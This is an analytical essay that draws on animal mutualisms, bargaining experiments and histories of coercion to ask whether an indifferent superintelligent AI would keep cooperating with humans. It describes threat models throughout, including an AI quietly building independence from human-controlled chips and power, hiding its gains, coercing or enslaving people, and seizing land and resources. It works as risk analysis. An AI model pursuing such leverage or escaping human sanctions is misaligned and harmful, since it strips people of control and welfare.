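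Higher-ranking monkeys could take most of the apple once a box was open. According to *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads*, a later parrot study inspired by this work, the trained females would not open a box while any higher-ranking monkey was nearby. One after another, the higher-ranking monkeys learned to wait about ten metres away. The females could not defend the food, but they could refuse to open the boxes. They would have lost this leverage if the higher-ranking monkeys had been able to open the boxes themselves.

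Supply and demand don't always have the expected effect, even among cleaner fish. *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* (Triki, Li Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier field experiment in which researchers removed half of the cleaners from a population. Each remaining cleaner then had more clients competing for it and could have got away with more biting. The clients jolted no more often than before, although each was cleaned less often than expected.

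Triki and colleagues suspect that hunger is the reason. In three laboratory experiments with live clients, cleaners that had just eaten caused fewer jolts than hungry ones. A full cleaner gains little from another mouthful of mucus. Good service, however, helps bring back a client that may return within 10 to 40 minutes, when the cleaner is hungry again. Needing a partner less can lead to treating it better. But when the researchers replaced the clients with plates of food and made the forbidden food much tastier than the permitted kind, well-fed cleaners cheated more.

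A cleaner fish's restraint depends on it getting full, after which more food is worth little to it. An agent with an *insatiable goal*, for which extra resources keep their value however many it already has, would never reach that point. Triki and colleagues suggest that ants might behave differently from cleaner fish for a similar reason, since a colony can turn extra food into more ants.

### Clover that can do without its bacteria

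The wasps, fish and monkeys still had a use for their partners. Clover shows what can happen when a substitute makes a partner much less useful.

Clover houses bacteria called rhizobia in nodules, which are small lumps on its roots. The bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Fertiliser supplies the same nitrogen without the bacteria. If nitrogen adds 10 units to a plant's growth and feeding the bacteria reduces it by 4, the plant gains 6 from the exchange. But if fertiliser already provides 8 of the 10 units, the bacteria add only 2, so the plant would grow better without them.

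At a research station in Michigan, scientists have fertilised six plots since 1989 and left six neighbouring plots unfertilised. After 33 years, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues collected soil from all twelve for *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown* (2026). They mixed a little of the soil with liquid and added it to pots that each held one clover seedling. They gave the seedlings no nitrogen, so the plants depended on bacteria in the added soil for it. After eight weeks, the plants with soil from fertilised plots had grown 55% less than those with soil from unfertilised plots.

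Part of the reason was that the mix of bacteria in the soil had changed. The type that usually lives in clover nodules at the site was about a third as common in the fertilised plots, and seedlings were less likely to form nodules when it was rare.

The other part was evolutionary. Rhizobia carry the genes for working with plants on a plasmid, a piece of DNA that can pass from one bacterium to another. A version of the plasmid that makes rhizobia poor partners was more than 28 times as common in the nodules of plants that received soil from fertilised plots. Those plants therefore had fewer suitable bacteria available, and the ones they took in were often worse partners.

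Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost benefit to each change, though they estimated the ecological effect at 0.44 standard deviations of plant growth and the evolutionary effect at 0.25. The difference between these estimates could easily be due to chance. The evidence for the evolutionary effect was weaker in this analysis (*p* = 0.069), but earlier work at the site supports it.

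Weese and colleagues tested 63 strains of rhizobia, taken from the same plots after 22 years of fertiliser, by growing clover with one strain at a time. Gordon, Klinger and colleagues (2016) recount in *Decoupled genomic elements and the evolution of partner quality in nitrogen‐fixing rhizobia* that plants given strains from the fertilised plots had fewer leaves, grew less and contained less chlorophyll. Gordon and colleagues linked much of the variation to a gene for the enzyme that captures nitrogen. But single strains affected growth much less than whole soil did, so Bedwell and colleagues went on to study the whole community of bacteria.

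Rhizobia overall were no rarer in the fertilised soil. Clover's usual partner had declined but some other kinds had increased, so the bacteria did not need the partnership to survive. Bedwell and colleagues measured the result after 33 years and could not tell what had caused it. Plants may have become less strict with poor partners. Grasses and other plants that make better use of nitrogen in the soil may have crowded out the clover, or other rhizobia may have crowded out the better partners.

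Whatever the cause, this is evidence that a mutualism may not survive once one side has a substitute for what the other provides. The damage also outlasted the substitute. When Bedwell and colleagues grew clover without fertiliser, it needed its old partners again, but they were scarcer and less able to help.

### Punishment needs something to withhold

Plants can defend themselves against bacteria that take food and give nothing back. Hammerstein and Noë describe experiments in which researchers kept the root bacteria (rhizobia) of soya bean plants in an atmosphere without nitrogen, so the bacteria had none to capture. The plants sent fewer resources to the parts of their roots where these bacteria lived. Biologists call this a *host sanction*.

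Yucca plants treat the moths that pollinate them in a similar way. A yucca moth lays eggs in the flowers it pollinates, and its larvae eat some of the seeds. If it lays too many eggs in one flower, the plant drops the flower, which leaves the larvae without food.

Hammerstein and Noë doubt that dropping overloaded flowers began as punishment. The first yucca to do it would have lost those flowers and died before moths in general evolved to behave better. More likely, the plants already had a way to stop wasting resources on damaged flowers and fruit, and it happened to hurt moths that overloaded flowers. The sanction then made the exchange stable without the plants needing to foresee that.

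A sanction works only if the partner needs what the punisher withholds. Rhizobia in a nodule depend on the plant for food and oxygen, so the plant can hurt them by cutting off the supply. It can't punish rhizobia living in the soil this way.

In these examples, it is also the large partner that sanctions the small one. Noë explains that a plant can't inspect bacteria one by one, so it accepts large numbers and then cuts off those that bring it no benefit, which often kills them. A single bacterium can't do the same to the plant. If an AI were much more powerful than people, such sanctions would make people useful to the AI but wouldn't make the AI treat them well.

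Humans could sanction an AI while they controlled something it needed, such as its electricity or the supply of new chips. This power would shrink as the AI learned to provide those things for itself. It might not disappear at once, since Gordon and colleagues cite short-term experiments in which plants continued to favour good partners even with plenty of nitrogen. But the nitrogen reduced only the plants' need for the bacteria. The bacteria in their nodules still depended as much as ever on food that the plants controlled.

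### Mitochondria, cattle and horses

Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. Cells have since become far more complex but still have mitochondria, which might suggest that a small, simple partner can remain valuable to a much more capable one indefinitely.

A cell needs the energy its mitochondria supply, and it controls how they reproduce. Most of the genes for building them are now in the cell's nucleus. A mitochondrion can't live on its own, and it passes on its genes only if the cell or its descendants survive, so the two have nearly the same interests. An AI's survival would not be tied to people's in this way once it could maintain and copy itself.

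Cells can lose their mitochondria when they have a substitute. In 2016, biologists reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, has none. A gut contains little oxygen, and the organism's ancestors had other ways to get energy. They probably kept their mitochondria for a time because these had another essential job, helping to make the clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins need. The ancestors then acquired bacterial genes that could do this job elsewhere in the cell, and the mitochondria disappeared.

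Complete losses like this are very rare. A partner that does several essential jobs may be safe for a long time, because replacing it requires a substitute for every one of them. People who expect AI to go on needing humans could reasonably cite this. But *Monocercomonoides* also shows that a partner that has been indispensable for a billion years can still be lost once its last essential job has a substitute.

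Partners can also become more dependent on each other. Bullhorn acacia trees feed and house ants that protect them from plant-eating animals. Hammerstein and Noë explain that the ants have lost the ability to digest sucrose, a common sugar that is almost absent from the tree's nectar. The tree's leaves lack the defensive chemicals that other acacias produce. Each now depends so heavily on the other that neither has much to gain by cheating.

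This pattern is the most hopeful for weaker partners, because the stronger one loses its own alternatives. But it arises because natural selection tends to remove abilities that take resources to maintain and bring no present benefit, so an acacia can't keep its chemical defences in case the ants leave one day.

Domesticated animals look like another counterexample. People are far more capable than cattle and chickens, yet both species have gained greatly in evolutionary fitness from their relationship with people, and there are now more than a billion cattle. But people still want the animals' meat, milk and eggs, and they decide which animals breed and how many.

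A species can multiply in a relationship with another species even when many of its members would be better off without it. Chickens raised for meat, for example, usually live only a few weeks. Male chicks from egg-laying breeds produce no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so hatcheries in many countries kill them soon after they hatch.

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell quickly when demand for their work did, from about 26 million around 1915 to only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs and carts as well as before, but tractors and trucks did the work more cheaply, so owners bred fewer horses and sent many to slaughter.

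American horse numbers later recovered somewhat, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping horses. This gives some reason to hope that an AI would find new uses for people or grow fond of them. But the new demand for horses came from human tastes that were unrelated to ploughing and that horses could not control.

### An agent that plans

Partners' alternatives can affect the terms of cooperation whatever kind of mind the partners have. Wasps adjust how much they help, and monkeys how much they groom, as those alternatives change. Fungi and plants, which have no brains, give more to partners that supply more. Bargaining theory predicts similar behavior from agents that calculate, and people also choose partners according to what they offer. It would be surprising if an AI that cooperated only for gain were an exception.

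However, evolution is a poor guide to how fast an AI would respond. The clover plots had decades of fertiliser, and mitochondria lasted for more than a billion years before the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* lost them. Natural selection can only act on useful variations once they appear, while an agent that plans can look for a substitute and build it. Triki and colleagues point out that people can watch a market develop and prepare for its future, which other organisms typically can't do. An AI could work towards independence while it still needed human help, as a company might design its own chips while still buying them from a supplier.

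An AI that plans is also unlikely to develop the kind of dependence that protects acacias and their ants. Hammerstein and Noë describe a model in which fungi that trade minerals for a plant's carbon gradually lose the ability to get carbon for themselves, because competition for plant partners rewards fungi that specialise. An agent with foresight could see the danger and maintain its own supply, even if that meant giving something up. The biological cases therefore probably make lasting mutual dependence between an AI and humans look more likely than it is.

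Foresight can also help the weaker partner, because an AI could keep people in reserve in a way that clover can't keep good bacteria for the year when the fertiliser stops. Suppose that the data centre's robots now do all of its work but break down one year in twenty, and that trained townspeople could then save 60 units of output. Keeping the townspeople trained would be worth up to 3 units a year to the AI on average (60 divided by 20), so it might keep them trained even though it didn't need them in most years. It would stop if a spare set of robots could do the same for 2 units a year.

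Selection might still affect AI in another way, if developers or markets keep copying some versions of a system and dropping others. That would change which goals and habits are common among AI systems, regardless of what any one system planned.

People can plan, which is perhaps the biggest difference between them and the weaker partners in these cases. Rhizobia could not prepare for fertiliser, and horses could not bargain for pasture before tractors replaced them. Humans can foresee that AI may come to need them less and bargain while they still have leverage, although an AI may not keep an agreement it expects to stop needing.

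## Cooperation between people of unequal power

Studies of people with unequal power are closer to the case of AI than studies of clover or wasps, because people can plan. In these studies, one party may have *better alternatives*, such as other partners or enough resources to manage alone, or more *power to harm* the other. Both improve the stronger party's terms. But in bargaining theory, better alternatives reduce how much that party gains by agreeing, while a threat that would harm only the other side increases it.

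### Punishing harder

*The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment on power to harm, in which 120 people played 50-round prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. Two players who cooperated earned 1 point each and two who defected earned nothing, while a lone defector earned 3 and the other player lost 2. After each round, either player could give up a point to punish the other. A "weak" player's punishment took away 1 point, and a "strong" player's took away 4. Players could also sit out a round, in which case neither could earn or lose points or punish the other.

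| Player | Partner | Cooperated, when both took part | Sat out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 70% | 12% |
| Weak | Strong | 77% | 19% |
| Strong | Strong | 84% | 8% |
| Strong | Weak | 78% | 4% |

Both strong and weak players cooperated more with a strong partner than with a weak one, but punishing defectors didn't make them more likely to cooperate. Weak players who had defected against a cooperative partner switched to cooperating 43% of the time if the partner let it pass and 35% of the time if the partner punished them, which is no clear difference. Between two strong players, punishment lowered that rate from 71% to 22%. Players were also more likely to sit out the next round after a punishment.

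Bone and colleagues let players sit out so that the strong could not coerce the weak. They define coercion as forcing someone into a position worse than avoiding the aggressor altogether. In this report's terms, a weak player could always return to its no-interaction baseline.

Other experiments removed that protection. *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* describes one in which a player demanded money from a partner and could punish a refusal. In theory nobody should bother to punish, so nobody should pay. But the players making demands punished more often and more severely as they gained experience, and most of their partners paid. In another experiment, a senior worker told a junior one how hard to work on a joint project and could punish disobedience. The seniors systematically exploited the juniors. Bone and colleagues add that juniors were more likely to obey when they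 didn't know how much the senior was earning. This suggests that an AI could get more out of people by hiding its gains.

The power to harm people therefore seems most useful against those who can't leave. The town in the data-centre example could refuse to work for the AI, but it couldn't avoid losing its river.

### Replacing a partner

Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, gave one player better alternatives. A "double player" played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two "single players" for 60 rounds. If both players in a game cooperated, each earned 30 cents, and if both defected, each earned 10. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 cents and the other player nothing. In some groups, a third single player waited without pay, and every ten rounds the double player could replace one of the other two with that person.

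Hilbe and colleagues classed double players as extortioners if they cooperated much less than their partners but still left those partners better off cooperating. Only 1 of the 17 double players who could not replace anyone was an extortioner, compared with 13 of the 29 who could.

In the groups with replacement, single players earned 22.1 cents a game under an ordinary double player and 16.1 cents under an extortioner. Extortioners earned 27.1 cents, 5 cents more than the other double players. The overall averages don't show this effect. Single players averaged 19.4 cents in groups with replacement and 18.8 cents in groups without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

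An individual player facing an extortioner still earned more than the 10 cents from mutual defection, and much more than someone waiting for a place. Most players in this position gave in. The few who resisted usually lost their places soon afterwards, and in questionnaires many of the replaced players seemed to regret how they had played at first. The option of replacing people also increased cooperation overall, so it would have looked like a success to anyone who measured only cooperation.

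People resist extortion more when nobody can replace them. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched people with either an extortionate or a generous player. Many of those facing extortion refused to cooperate fully. This reduced the extortioner's earnings more than their own, so extortion ended up earning less than generosity. The language models that de Melo and colleagues tested also resisted an extortionate partner, but in both studies the extortioner couldn't replace the other player.

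The 2016 result also gives some reason for hope, since 16 of the 29 double players did not become extortioners even though extortion was profitable. Fairness or sympathy may have stopped them, but neither would stop an AI that cooperated only for gain.

### When both sides can choose

Partner choice can make a division fairer when both sides can choose. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, simulated a population whose members chose partners based on how the pair would divide what it produced. The most successful strategy was to divide it in proportion to each partner's contribution.

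Suppose that some people's work brings in 60 and other people's brings in 30. If one of each work together, they bring in 90. The more productive partner won't accept an equal split of 45, or anything else below 60, because they could get 60 by working with someone equally productive. The less productive partner could likewise get 30 with someone similar, so they won't accept less than 30. The only division that keeps them together is 60 for the more productive partner and 30 for the other.

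People also care about fairness when they choose partners. In an experiment reported in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* (Raihani and Barclay, 2016), most people preferred the richer of two equally fair partners, but chose a poor, fair partner over a rich, stingy one. The preference for the poor, fair partner was stronger when wealth was unstable, perhaps because a rich partner might not stay rich.

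None of this guarantees weaker parties a good living. As the title of *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* indicates, letting people choose their partners can also widen gaps in resources, because productive people prefer to work with one another. Dividing rewards in proportion to contribution would also give people very little if AI produced nearly everything, as in Restrepo's model of wages. People would get even that little only if they could go back to working with one another, which would be hard if AI had taken the land and energy they needed.

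### Unequal resources

A rich party has better alternatives in the sense that it loses less if cooperation fails. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues studied this in *Social dilemmas among unequals* with a two-player public goods game. The players may receive different numbers of tokens each round, and the experimenter multiplies each player's contribution by that player's productivity before dividing the total equally.

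Let *e* be a player's tokens per round, *r* the player's productivity and *p* the chance of another round. Full cooperation can last only if, for each player,

*p* × (partner's *r* × partner's *e*)/2 ≥ (1 − own *r*/2) × own *e*

The right side is what a player saves by contributing nothing this round, and the left side is what the player loses next round if the partner then stops contributing. With a productivity of 1.6 for both players and *p* close to 1, the condition fails once one player receives more than 80% of the tokens, and that player would then do better if neither contributed.

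But it also matters who is more productive. The table divides 100 tokens into 75 and 25, the same three-to-one ratio as in the experiments, and uses the productivities from Hauser and colleagues' experiment. The last column comes from *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026), which repeated the experiment with 550 people.

| Productivity of richer and poorer player | Richer player's gain if both give everything | Poorer player's gain | Rounds in which both did |
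|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.6 | 5 | 55 | 26.1% |
| 1.9 and 1.3 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 43.5% |
| 1.3 and 1.9 | −2.5 | 47.5 | 18.3% |

Full cooperation was most common where the richer player gained most from it. In both experiments, the pairs in the second row also produced the largest surplus, exceeding even pairs with equal tokens and productivity. Cooperation can therefore survive a large gap in resources if the stronger party still gains enough from it.

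The rules of these games also protect the poorer player by splitting the proceeds equally. In the second row, when both players gave everything, the richer player supplied 81% of the value and received half. An AI would have no reason to accept such a rule unless someone could enforce it.

Wang and colleagues had another 554 people play a version in which each player received a fixed reward, but only if the pair's combined contributions reached a threshold. Pairs with unequal tokens missed the threshold more often, whichever player was more productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that such players may disagree about what is fair, since the richer player may think both should give the same amount, while the poorer one may think both should give the same proportion of their tokens. Inequality can therefore hinder cooperation even when both sides would benefit from cooperating.

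### Using force to worsen the alternatives

Employers throughout history have combined both kinds of inequality by using force to worsen workers' alternatives. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who offers a worker a contract and also decides how much force to threaten. If the worker's alternative is worth *u*, a threat of size *g* reduces it to *u* − *g*, because a worker who refuses the contract suffers that much harm before escaping.

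The employer can't observe effort directly, so it pays a wage only when the work succeeds. Each extra unit of force lets it cut that wage by one unit. A worker who tries harder succeeds more often and so must be paid more often, which increases the employer's savings from using force.

In this model, better alternatives protect workers by raising what they can get by leaving and by reducing coercion. A worker with a good alternative needs more pay for the same effort, so the employer settles for less effort and has less to gain from force. For example, if a worker's alternative is worth 30 and force takes away 10, the worker is left with 20. If the alternative improves to 40 and the employer uses less force, so that it takes away only 7, the worker is left with 33.

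In the model, more productive employers also use more force, because effort is worth more to them. Workers are therefore worse off under a more productive employer, whereas in an ordinary labour market such employers usually pay more. If the same held for AI, a more capable system might have more use for human work and treat the workers worse.

The second protection depends on effort being hard to observe. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if an employer could dictate effort, workers' alternatives would no longer affect how much force it used. An AI that could monitor people closely enough might be able to dictate their effort.

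Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model also helps to explain why scarce labour might increase coercion in some cases and reduce it in others. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that employers are more likely to turn to slavery or serfdom when workers are scarce and wages would otherwise be high, while many historians believe that the scarcity of workers after the Black Death helped to end serfdom in western Europe. In the model, scarcity raises the price of what workers produce, which makes force more profitable, but it also raises what they could earn elsewhere, which makes force less profitable. Coercion increases if the first effect is larger.

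Serfs in western Europe could escape to towns that needed workers, but in eastern Europe serfdom grew harsher when the population fell. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this may be because western buyers wanted the region's crops while its towns were few and weak. Being needed can therefore make people worse off if they have nowhere else to go. This weakens the argument that humans will be safe because an AI will need their work.

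Employers can also get governments to worsen workers' alternatives. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, by Dippel, Greif and Trefler, studies 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies from the end of slavery in 1838 until 1913. In their model, plantation owners lobby the government to evict and jail people who farm small plots they don't own, because workers who can't farm for themselves will accept lower wages.

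### From treaties to battles

Relations between the United States and Native American nations show how terms can change as one side grows stronger over a century. The Native nations lost alternatives as well as relative military strength. Many could deal with either France or Britain until 1763, when France gave up its claims in the region. That year, Britain also declared that only the Crown could buy their land. The United States later reserved this right for its federal government, so a nation that wanted to sell had only one buyer.

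At first, the colonial powers signed treaties with American Indians because they weren't strong enough to win by force, according to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, describes using software to compare the language of about 600 treaties and other agreements from 1784 to 1911 and rank them by harshness. They became harsher from the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger. A change in 1871 that gave the House of Representatives more say over them had little effect on their harshness. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, also concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less for land.

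In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why Native Americans and whites increasingly fought when both should have preferred a settlement. As The American Conservative describes their model, the answer depends on how the cost of fighting compares with that of negotiating.

Suppose settlers want a valley and would lose 25 in time and trouble by negotiating for it. The table shows the most they would pay for the land as their expected losses from fighting fall.

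| Settlers' cost of taking the valley by force | Most they would pay for it |
|---|---|
| 70 | 45 |
| 40 | 15 |
| 20 | Nothing, because fighting is cheaper than negotiating |

The price falls first, and then trade stops. The historical record roughly fits this pattern. According to a summary of Anderson and McChesney's work quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles increased sharply while treaties ceased. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* dates the end of the more peaceful period to about 1830. Either way, the terms were already getting worse while treaties were still common, so no one could have foreseen the change by counting treaties.

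The summary in Reason links the change to the standing army that the government set up during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias. Afterward, they could ask Washington to send soldiers. The people who wanted the land bore less of the burden of fighting, even if the burden on the country as a whole was as large as before. Machines that fight could have a similar effect.

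Railways and immigration also made the land more valuable to settlers, so military strength may explain only part of the change. Counting every treaty as trade makes the early period look more voluntary than it was, since officials obtained many of the later treaties by fraud or threats.

### When the weaker side fights harder

The weaker side in a conflict often loses by less than the difference in resources suggests. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the *paradox of power* in 1991. The weaker side narrows the gap by putting a larger fraction of its resources into fighting, because it loses little by producing less and can gain a lot by taking some of what the other side produces.

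In a simple version of his model, each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. All production goes into a common pot, and each side's share of the pot equals its share of the total fighting effort. If the two sides have *R* in total and put *x* and *y* into fighting, the first side gets

(*x*/(*x* + *y*)) × (*R* − *x* − *y*)

Its best choice of *x* satisfies *y*(*R* − *x* − *y*) = *x*(*x* + *y*), and the other side's best choice of *y* satisfies the same equation with *x* and *y* swapped. Both equations hold only if *x* and *y* are each a quarter of *R*. A side that has less than that puts everything it has into fighting. The table shows the results for a total of 120.

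| Resources of stronger and weaker side | Put into fighting | Final income |
|---|---|---|
| 80 and 40 | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 |
| 90 and 30 | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 |
| 108 and 12 | 26 and 12 | 56 and 26 |
| 119 and 1 | 10 and 1 | 99 and 10 |

The weaker side catches up completely if the stronger has no more than three times its resources. Above that ratio, the weaker side is already putting everything it has into fighting, so it stays behind, though by less than at the start.

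The paradox fails when fighting is so decisive that a small advantage wins nearly everything. Suppose each side's share of the pot depended on the fourth power of its fighting effort, so that twice the effort would win sixteen times as much. Sides that started with 108 and 12 would then end up with 79 and 6, widening the ratio between them from 9 to 1 to about 13 to 1.

A more capable side might also get more out of the same effort. If each side had 60 units, but every unit of the stronger side's effort counted for 100 of the weaker side's, the weaker side would put about 55 into fighting and end up with about 5, while the stronger would put in about 5 and end up with 55. The model also leaves out the possibility that one side wipes out the other, after which the survivor would have no reason to keep fighting or to share anything.

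### How much larger the gap with AI could be

These gaps in power are small compared with the one that might separate people from a superintelligence. In Bone and colleagues' study, strong players could punish four times as hard as weak ones, and in Hauser and colleagues' study, richer players had three times as many tokens as poorer ones. The United States had a far greater advantage over Native nations by the 1870s, but its soldiers were no more intelligent than the people they fought.

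The stronger people also needed food, water and sleep, and their opponents could hurt them. Feudal lords and plantation owners depended on other people's work, however badly they treated the workers.

Powerful people could also feel sympathy for weaker people, although it often failed to protect them. Campaigners in Britain helped end slavery in the West Indies, where most of them had never been. The House of Representatives passed the Indian Removal Act of 1830 by only a handful of votes, partly because many members thought it was wrong to drive Native people from their land. An AI that didn't care about people would lack this sympathy, and once it could defend and maintain itself, it might not share people's needs or vulnerabilities either.

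## When a stronger party would rather trade or tax than seize

Strong parties often take less than they could. Warlords have taxed villages they could have looted, and armed traders have paid for ivory they could have stolen. Cases like these are relevant to premise 3 of the argument for a cooperative superintelligence, which is that an AI gets more by trading with humans than by seizing what they have.

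The economist Henry Thompson draws on such cases to argue that even an AI that doesn't care about people would probably not ruin them. He starts with the paperclip-making AI described earlier, which needs zinc that humans own. He then removes people's protections one at a time to see what would still restrain the AI.

### Punishment and flight

At first, people can punish theft, for example by limiting the AI's electricity or computing, but the threat deters the AI only if they would carry it out. Suppose that retaking stolen zinc and punishing the AI would cost people 20. They would respond to a theft that cost them 50, so the AI buys that much zinc instead of stealing it. But they would tolerate a theft that cost them 10, so the AI can safely commit it. Thompson compares this to ordinary crime, some of which societies tolerate because stopping all of it would cost too much.

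He next makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals. Each AI can steal only from people in its own area, and people can move some of their zinc production to the area of a rival that takes less. The idea goes back to the economist Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that towns must compete for residents who can move away. The AI can now *skim*, taking little enough that people stay. If it ever takes everything, people leave for good, and it has less to steal in every later year. An AI that cares enough about those later years will skim.

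Skimming is still theft. Since nobody can punish the AI, it never pays for zinc in this case.

People also need to be able to take their work to another AI's territory, which is easier for a programmer than for someone whose work depends on a zinc mine. The rival AIs must also compete with each other. Thompson accepts that they might collude, which would leave people with nowhere to go. Mohseni adds that all the AIs run by one developer may bargain as a single party, so people with a thousand AIs to choose from might have only one or two real options. Even when AIs do compete, people can't get more from an AI than their help is worth to it.

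### A ruler that plans to stay

In the third case, one AI dominates and nobody can escape it. Thompson argues that the AI would tax people instead of taking everything, because it would want them to keep producing.

This reasoning comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who asked in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) why people in 1920s China seemed to prefer a warlord who taxed them heavily to bandits who robbed them and moved on. A *roving bandit* takes whatever he can, because he won't be there to benefit from anything he leaves behind. People then have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. A *stationary bandit* keeps other thieves out and robs the same people every year, so he gets more by taking only part of what they produce. Olson calls this stake in their output an *encompassing interest*.

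A stationary bandit still takes as much as he profitably can. Suppose people would produce 100 if nobody taxed them, and produce 1 less for each percentage point of tax. At a tax rate of 40%, they produce 60 and the ruler gets 24. At 50%, they produce 50 and he gets 25. At 60%, they produce 40 and he gets 24. He therefore chooses 50%, and the people keep 25 instead of the 100 they would have had without the tax.

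Olson's stationary bandit will spend money on roads, as long as each dollar brings in at least another dollar of tax. Olson likens him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and contrasts him with a wolf that preys on elk. Ranchers also decide when to slaughter their cattle, so the comparison is only partly comforting.

Whether an AI would tax or seize depends on its patience. Let *S* be what it gets in the year it seizes everything, *s* what it gets in each year after that, and *T* what it could get every year by taxing. A unit of income next year is worth *δ* units now, where *δ*, the discount factor, is less than 1. Taxing forever is then worth *T* + *δT* + *δ*²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − *δ*). Taxing is at least as good as seizing when

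*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the discount factor must be at least 60/90, or two thirds. At exactly two thirds, both plans are worth 120. The same condition applies when people can flee to a rival, where *T* is the income from skimming and *s* is what the AI can still get after they leave.

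There is good evidence that armed groups settle down when taxing pays. Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, studied eastern Congo during rises in demand for two minerals, coltan and gold. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, so armed groups settled at the coltan mines, where they taxed output and provided protection. Gold is easy to hide, so they settled in the villages where people spent their income from gold. Having a stationary bandit made people better off.

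In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that real dictators fit Olson's theory, because rulers such as Stalin and Mao were not trying to maximise profits. An AI that wanted only paperclips might fit it better. But it might also want something from people besides income, such as certainty that they would never build a rival AI, which taxing them wouldn't provide.

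### Selling what does not exist yet

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. Robbery looks inevitable because the AI has no future income to protect, but Thompson draws a solution from African history.

Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, used the reports of about 20 European travellers to study how villagers in west central Africa dealt with caravans of traders in the late nineteenth century. The caravans, which often had 70 or 80 members, stood to gain from robbing any village with a full storehouse. The traders controlled the supply of guns and could escape to the coast after a raid, while the villagers were tied to the places where they worked.

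The villagers protected themselves by keeping little in stock and selling on credit. A trader paid in advance with goods such as tobacco and alcohol, which the villagers used up before anyone could take them back. They then collected ivory, rubber or beeswax for him, sometimes over months or years. A caravan could therefore expect to get much more by paying than by raiding. The debt also gave traders a reason to keep the villagers alive and to punish other caravans that robbed them.

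In Thompson's version, people produce only as much zinc as they need themselves. The AI can steal that small amount, ignore people and do something else, or pay in advance for more. Suppose the extra zinc would be worth 50 units to the AI on delivery, and ignoring people is worth 30 units now. The AI pays in advance if a unit of value on delivery is worth at least 0.6 units now.

People keep their side of the deal because the AI would otherwise take what little they have. But Thompson's payoffs don't include the work people would save by breaking the deal. If they cared more about avoiding that work than about keeping their few possessions, they would break it, and an AI that foresaw this wouldn't pay them.

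Credit also protects only wealth that does not exist yet. Leeson found that it worked poorly for villages whose wealth was livestock or slaves, because a caravan could take that wealth by force. The travellers' reports rarely mention credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a larger part of the trade, but mention it often in the second half, when ivory, rubber and wax mattered more. Villages that couldn't hide their wealth demanded tribute from traders before doing business. The patient traders paid it, which helped make up for what the impatient ones stole.

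Much of what an AI might want from people already exists, such as land, power stations and the zinc in the ground, so a stronger AI could seize it rather than trade for it. People can refuse to mine the zinc, but refusing gives them leverage only if the AI can't mine it without them.

### What people end up with

The table shows what happens in each of Thompson's cases.

| People's remaining protection | What a patient AI does | What an impatient AI does |
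|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft, and would | Buys the zinc at the market price | The same |
| They can move to a rival AI | Takes part of the zinc every year | Takes everything once, after which people flee to a rival that takes less |
| The AI has a lasting stake in their output | Takes part of the zinc every year | Takes everything, then whatever people still produce |
| They can refuse to produce | Pays the market price in advance | Ignores them, and they live at subsistence level |

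Thompson writes that people do worse in each successive case, but by his own payoffs they do as well in the last case as in the first if the AI is patient. This is because he lets people choose how much to produce in the last case but not in the third. If an AI ruler's subjects could also refuse to produce more than they needed, the ruler might have to pay them too. But an AI that stayed could force them to work, which was much harder for a passing caravan.

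In the second and third cases people survive, but they lose something every year and get nothing in return. This puts them below their no-interaction baseline, so neither case is a mutualism. People can fall below that baseline even when the AI takes nothing. In the last case with an impatient AI, they stay poor because producing more would attract theft.

Olson's claim that people gain from a stationary bandit compares life under such a ruler with life among roving bandits, and Sánchez de la Sierra studied villages where armed groups were already a threat. Most people today live under governments that keep order and can't take whatever they like, so an AI that ruled like a stationary bandit would leave them worse off.

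Thompson also considers an AI that enslaves people. He expects it to behave like a rational slave owner, providing food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract over the long run, and avoiding torture that reduced output. He calls this a protection against gratuitous cruelty, but it would not protect people from cruelty that increased output. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of forced labour, for example, more productive employers use more force.

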